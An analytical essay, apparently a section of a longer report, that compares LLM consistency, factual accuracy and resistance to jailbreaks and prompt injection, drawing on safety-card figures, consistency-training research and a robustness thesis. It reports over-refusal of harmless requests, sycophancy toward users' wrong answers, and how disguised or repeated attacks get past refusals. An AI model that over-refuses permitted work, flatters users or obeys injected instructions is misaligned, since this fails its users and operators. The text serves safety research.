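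The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a bold conclusion from zero failures in 129 scenarios, although it also notes that OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved. That result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. Attackers who study auto mode may also find approaches that Anthropic's testers didn't try.

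Older figures were much worse. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, gives a success rate of about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. According to the security company Aikido, the report's chart of success rates covers models released from May 2024 to August 2025. So the 50% figure is a poor estimate for the best current models, but many companies may still run older ones.

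### Over-refusal, delay and computation

An attack success rate means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Anthropic measures both with requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas. The harmless requests deal with sensitive subjects, so a model would probably refuse ordinary questions, such as those about refunds, less often.

| Model and setting | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
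|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, without a system prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Claude Opus 5, in the Claude app | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without a system prompt | 96.65% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, in the Claude app | 99.20% | 1.54% |

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions an operator gives a model. With the app's system prompt, unsafe responses from Opus 5 were less than half as common, but over-refusals were five times as common. Some of the difference may come from reasoning, which was always on in the app but not in the other setting.

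The trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones is harder in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. In a coding test with 61 malicious and 61 permitted requests, each run ten times, Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests and helped with 91.6% of permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 89.0% and helped with 99.8%. Sonnet 5 therefore refused the equivalent of two more malicious requests than Opus 5, but helped with about five fewer permitted ones. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped with the largest share of permitted requests and refused the smallest share of malicious ones.

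Better training can reduce both unsafe responses and wrongful refusals. OpenAI says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5, and gave a harmless response to 99.71% of harmful requests.

Those figures leave out separate classifiers, which make mistakes of their own. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing its classifiers' false alarms. The commentator thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the classifiers for Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than those for Claude Fable 5. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change, since Anthropic now lets Opus 5 look for security flaws in source code. A lower block rate doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier has become more accurate.

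Every check also takes time and computation. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers and says this takes significant computation, but gives no figure. Checks delay a task only if the agent has to wait for them. If a check took a fifth of a second and an agent waited for it before each of 50 actions, the task would take ten seconds longer. Monitoring actions afterwards avoids the delay, but it may detect an unauthorised refund only after the airline has paid it.

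## Whether consistency, factual accuracy and resistance to attack are one property

The evidence doesn't support treating consistency, factual accuracy and resistance to attack as one property. The failures have a similar form, and one training method can reduce several of them, but a model can do well on one property and badly on another. Consistency is the cheapest to test, because an airline can repeat questions to its assistant without looking up any rules or hiring attackers, but the airline can't infer the other two properties from the result.

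### The case for one property

Most of the failures fit one description. Something in the input changed that should have made no difference, and the output changed anyway.

| Failure | What should stay the same | What should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | The answer | A new random draw |
| Prompt sensitivity | The answer | The wording |
| Sycophancy | The answer | The user's opinion |
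| Jailbreak | The refusal | The disguise |
| Prompt injection | The user's task | The hidden instructions |

For example, if the airline's assistant refuses a fraudster's plain request for a refund, it should refuse again when he disguises the request as a role-play.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply this reasoning to these two failures. In both, the model behaves well when a user asks directly and badly when the prompt contains some extra text. They argue that developers should treat some such problems as failures of consistency. In a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, Maloyan (2026) goes further and attributes jailbreaks, prompt injections and even hidden triggers planted during training to the same cause, models' sensitivity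 to small variations in a sequence of tokens.

Hallucination is much harder to fit into the table. When the assistant invents a deadline for partner flights, the question is not a disguised version of one it would answer better. The switch from the airline's own flights to the partner's is a relevant change, and the assistant should respond by abstaining. It fails because it still gives an answer, as it did for the airline's own flights.

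### Training a model to ignore irrelevant text

Irpan and colleagues tested two training methods that use pairs of prompts. The "clean" prompt contains only the question or request, and the "wrapped" prompt adds something irrelevant, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer or a role-play that disguises a harmful request.

The first method, Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and others. The model answers the clean prompt, and developers then train it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. If $x_c$ is the clean prompt, $x_w$ the wrapped prompt and $y_c$ the model's answer to the clean prompt, training minimises

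$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\ln p_\theta(y_c \mid x_w),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give its original answer despite the extra text.

The second method, Activation Consistency Training (ACT), was new. It compares the model's activations on the two prompts and ignores the answer. If $h_{t,l}$ is the list of activations at token $t$ and layer $l$ of the network, and $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training, the loss is the average squared distance

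$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|\,h_{t,l}(x_w;\theta) - h_{t,l}(x_c;\theta_0)\,\big\|^2.$$

The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all tokens made the model's behaviour diverge.

Before training anything, the researchers tested whether matching activations would help. They recorded a small model's activations on clean multiple-choice questions and copied them into the model while it read the same questions with a user's wrong suggestion added. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. This is close to the best possible result. The model got 39% of the clean questions wrong, so if it spread those errors evenly over three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one about 13% of the time even if it ignored the user.

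They then trained five models to resist sycophancy and, separately, to resist jailbreaks. The sycophancy columns show how often a model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested. The jailbreak columns show how often attacks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests that the researchers disguised in 1,068 prompts.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided: before | After BCT | After ACT | Jailbreak success: before | After BCT | After ACT |
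|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% | 54% | 2% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% | 71% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% | 89% | 34% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% | 76% | 11% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% | 68% | 3% | 52% |

BCT reduced both sycophancy and jailbreaks in every model, which is the best evidence here for the unified view. It did so with a single training method and no human-written answers, and the gains against jailbreaks were large. ACT reduced sycophancy about as well as BCT but was much worse at preventing jailbreaks on the three newer models.

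The jailbreak results don't measure the worst case. The test used both disguises that the models had seen in training and new ones, but nobody adapted an attack to the trained models. Even at Gemini's 3%, about 31 of the 1,068 prompts worked, and an attacker needs only one of them. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini ran with its reasoning turned off.

### What the training cost

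BCT made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. The share it answered fell from 98% to 73% on one set of 105 requests that look harmful but aren't, and from 90% to 78% on another set of 86. Part of the drop comes from how Irpan and colleagues chose the final version of each model, since milder settings led to fewer refusals of harmless requests but a smaller gain in safety. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help, but did not test this.

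ACT had much less effect on harmless requests. On the first set, it lowered the share of requests Gemini answered from 98% to 95%, and two Gemma models answered every request after ACT. But ACT also gave Gemini much weaker protection, and about half of the ClearHarm attacks still succeeded.

The effects on factual accuracy were mixed. After sycophancy training with either method, scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original, and the two 27-billion-weight models improved slightly. Jailbreak training with BCT did not lower the scores of the two Gemma 3 models, but Gemini scored 85.4% after it, compared with 90.3% for the untrained model in a different table of the paper. If both tables used the same test conditions, the training lowered Gemini's accuracy by about five points.

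The method also depends on the model already behaving well. For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused when stated plainly but granted when disguised. Without such a filter, they warn, the same training could make a model consistently unsafe. Similarly, if the assistant wrongly tells passengers they have 90 days to claim, BCT would teach it to repeat that answer however a passenger argues, making it more consistent but the mistake harder to correct.

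### Where the measures come apart

Consistency alone can't show whether a model is safe. A model that grants every request is perfectly consistent, and disguising a harmful request doesn't change its behaviour because it would have complied anyway. A model that refuses every request is just as consistent and never states a falsehood or helps an attacker, but it is useless.

Resistance to attack can also improve without any change in the model. If the airline's payment software blocks late refunds, fraud falls, but the assistant's answers vary as much as before and include as many made-up deadlines.

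The properties also require different statistics, since average performance matters most with honest passengers and worst-case performance matters most with fraudsters. Two assistants with the same average performance could therefore lead to very different fraud losses.

The standards for judging an output also differ, since facts determine whether a statement is false, but somebody has to choose the rule for what counts as harmful. Instructions for opening a lock can be accurate for both a locksmith and a burglar, and the developer has to decide who may have them. When developers change such a rule, old training examples become wrong even though no fact has changed, a problem Irpan and colleagues call specification staleness. BCT reduces this problem because the model generates new target answers each time, under the rules it currently follows.

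This difference weakens the unified description in the table above. Each row contains something that "should make no difference", but deciding what belongs there takes a different kind of judgement in each case. For a reworded question, the judgement is whether two sentences mean the same thing. For sycophancy, it is whether the user has offered evidence. For a jailbreak, it is whether a claim such as "I'm a supervisor" gives the user any authority. An assistant could be good at one of these judgements and bad at another.

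Three invented assistants show how far the scores can diverge.

| Assistant | Same answer after rewording | False answers to ordinary questions | Attacks that obtain an undue refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 3% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 12% | 1% |

Assistant A learned an old version of the refund policy and repeats it consistently, including the parts that are now wrong. Assistant B looks up the current policy but often switches between giving the right answer and saying it isn't sure, so it is less consistent but makes few false statements. Assistant C runs on a mediocre model, but separate software checks every payment.

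If we convert the columns so that higher is better and average them, A scores 73, B 79 and C 86. An airline whose assistant only answers questions, and can't pay refunds, should still prefer B, but the average hides the information the airline needs to make that choice.

### Competing research definitions

Some researchers define robustness broadly enough to include consistency, factual accuracy and resistance to attack. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), defines it as keeping performance, reliability and intended behaviour consistent despite changes in inputs, contexts or data. Intended behaviour includes accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness, and the changes include deliberate manipulation. Under this definition, almost any bad output could count as a lack of robustness.

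Kumar and Mishra, however, call robustness "not a monolithic property" and divide it into seven overlapping dimensions. One is resistance to attack. Another, "consistency and reliability of outputs", covers both contradictory answers and hallucinations. That grouping is awkward because a model that repeats the same falsehood is consistent but unreliable. The survey on audio models avoids this problem by treating hallucination separately from robustness. The EU's AI Act puts most attacks under cybersecurity rather than robustness.

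Kumar and Mishra also suggest that making a model more consistent lowers its vulnerability to attack. They make this claim in the caption of a conceptual diagram, not as a measured result. In the same caption, they warn that enforcing consistency too rigidly could make a model less able to adapt to new inputs.

Maloyan uses "robustness" for two different quantities. Adversarial robustness is 1 minus the highest risk from any attack the tester allows. The other quantity measures how little a model's probabilities move when somebody makes a small edit to the prompt:

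$$R_{\text{stab}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,1 - \sup_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{JS}}\big(p_t(\cdot \mid x),\, p_t(\cdot \mid x')\big)\right].$$

- $x$ is the original prompt, and $B_\varepsilon(x)$ contains every version of it within a permitted amount of editing.
- $p_t$ gives the model's probabilities for token $t$ of a reference answer that is $T$ tokens long.
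- $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The subscript in $R_{\text{stab}}$ is short for "stability", but Maloyan stresses that the quantity measures robustness and is not a separate concept. Both $R_{\text{stab}}$ and adversarial robustness depend on the worst change in a permitted set. They differ mainly in what counts as damage. Adversarial robustness falls only when an attack produces a forbidden output, while $R_{\text{stab}}$ falls whenever the probabilities move, whether the new answer is better, worse or equally good. An assistant that always approves refunds with complete certainty therefore has a perfect $R_{\text{stab}}$ of 1.

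A high stability score can also hide a large increase in risk. Suppose an assistant answers refund claims with one word and has a 0.01% probability of saying "yes" to an undue one. A small edit raises that probability to 1%, making a fraudster 100 times as likely to succeed. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is only about 0.005, which gives a stability score of 0.995.

### When consistency does limit attacks

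Maloyan proves one exact connection between consistency and resistance to attack. Let $R_{\text{class}}$ be the share of prompts on which no permitted small edit changes the model's decision, and let $V$ be the average rate at which attacks produce a forbidden output. If $\beta$ is the share of unaltered prompts that already produce one, then

$$V \le \beta + (1 - R_{\text{class}}).$$

An attack can lead to a forbidden output only if the model would have produced one anyway or the attack changes its decision. Suppose the airline collects claims that should be refused and finds that the assistant approves 2% of them without any attack. For 97% of the claims, no small edit changes the decision. Attacks that use only small edits can then succeed on at most 5% of the claims, because 2% are already approved and a small edit can change the decision on only 3%.

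The limit works in only one direction. An assistant with low consistency may still resist attacks, because it might be switching between two acceptable replies. An assistant that approves every undue claim has an $R_{\text{class}}$ of 1 but also a $\beta$ of 1, so high consistency doesn't imply safety. The airline therefore has to find out how the assistant behaves on ordinary claims before it can infer anything about attacks from consistency.

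The proof also requires every attack to stay within the permitted edits. Jailbreaks and prompt injections often add whole paragraphs, so the proof doesn't cover them. Maloyan hypothesizes that vulnerability to such attacks also tends to rise as consistency falls, but each tester would have to estimate the numbers in this hypothesis from data. There is no similar proof for $R_{\text{stab}}$.

A small experiment in the thesis shows how little we can learn about correctness from these scores. Maloyan gave GPT-4o mini 20 prompts and made five small edits to each, such as inserting a word or changing the punctuation. Only 5% of the edits left the full answer unchanged, and the approximate $R_{\text{stab}}$ was 0.115. These scores look alarming partly because they count a harmless change of wording as a change of answer. The model also wrote each answer separately, so once two answers diverged,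 the calculation compared words from different parts of different sentences. The experiment did not check whether any of the answers were correct.

### When a refusal depends on chance

Refusals are one case where consistency and resistance to attack overlap. A model samples a refusal like any other text, so it can refuse a request in one run and grant it in the next.

Suppose the assistant has a 95% chance of refusing a particular refund claim that it should refuse. Two runs will agree about 90% of the time, which looks fairly consistent. But a fraudster who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one refund. The airline could easily miss the problem, because the assistant would pass a single test 95% of the time and five tests in a row 77% of the time. Maloyan similarly lists poor reproducibility as a security threat, because a vulnerability that appears only in some runs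 can hide the real risk.

Lowering the temperature makes the assistant more consistent but doesn't reliably make it safer. If each response is a single word, temperature zero cuts the fraudster's chance with this claim from 5% per try to zero, ignoring rounding errors. But if he finds a disguise that raises the probability of approval to 55%, he succeeds with it every time at temperature zero.

Repeated attacks on commercial models don't show how much of the risk comes from chance, because attackers often change their wording as they retry. A tester would have to send exactly the same attack with many random seeds to measure how much a refusal depends on chance, then repeat the process with different wordings to measure how much it depends on the wording.

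### Do the scores rise together?

The five models in Irpan's study give a rough idea of how the properties are related before any special training. Models with higher MMLU scores were also much better at resisting a user's wrong suggestion, with a correlation of about 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. The test itself produces some of this correlation, because a model that doesn't know the answer may choose the user's wrong option by chance. But chance would explain only about 10 points of the 37-point gap between the most and least sycophantic models.

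Resistance to jailbreaks did not follow the same pattern. The five models' rankings by sycophancy and by vulnerability to ClearHarm attacks had zero correlation. Gemma 2 2B was the most sycophantic and had the lowest MMLU score, yet it was the hardest to jailbreak. It also refused the most requests in one of the two sets of harmless requests, so its resistance may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. Five models, four of them from one family, are too few to estimate a correlation with any confidence, but they do show that the two rankings can differ.

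More recent models show a similar split. In Dilmegani's test of questions whose answers were missing from a document, Claude Opus 4.8 invented evidence about ten times as often as GPT-5.5. But on the Gray Swan benchmark of prompt injections (instructions hidden in the documents a model reads), attacks succeeded within 15 tries almost four times as often against GPT-5.5 as against Opus 4.8. An airline choosing between these two models could not have used either result to predict the other. However, Anthropic ran the Gray Swan test itself, and another pair of models might show the opposite pattern.

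A model can also be more consistent without being more accurate. In the medical study, the more consistent models made more of the mistakes in a known set. Across all models, better training may well improve several properties at once, especially when the comparison includes very weak models. But that overall trend is much less useful to a buyer, who usually has to choose among a few strong models.

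### Does training for one property improve another?

Irpan and colleagues trained models separately against sycophancy and jailbreaks, and did not test whether training against one also helped with the other. Their results therefore show that the same method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), can fix both problems. If the two were the same problem, we would also expect fixing one to fix the other, which remains untested in their work.

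Another method in the study, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), gives some indirect evidence against this. DPO trains a model to prefer one response over another, in this case its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one. On Gemini, DPO cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 68% to 3.5%, about as well as BCT did. But when the researchers used it against sycophancy, Gemini avoided the user's wrong answer only 73% of the time, down from 86% before training. The two faults may still be related, since the training examples differed and Gemini was already fairly resistant to sycophancy, but the result shows that a developer can't assume a remedy for one will work on the other.

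The internal measurements also complicate the idea of a single underlying property, because even one behaviour can improve through different changes inside a model. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, BCT and ACT reduced it by almost the same amount, but BCT made the model's activations on clean and wrapped prompts less alike, while ACT kept them close together.

To test for transfer, researchers could train one copy of a model against sycophancy and another against jailbreaks, then measure both copies on sycophancy, jailbreaks, hallucination and over-refusal. They should also include cases where the extra text matters, because Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text may learn to ignore too much. The airline's assistant should not change its answer because a passenger is disappointed, but it should take into account her saying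 that the airline cancelled her flight.
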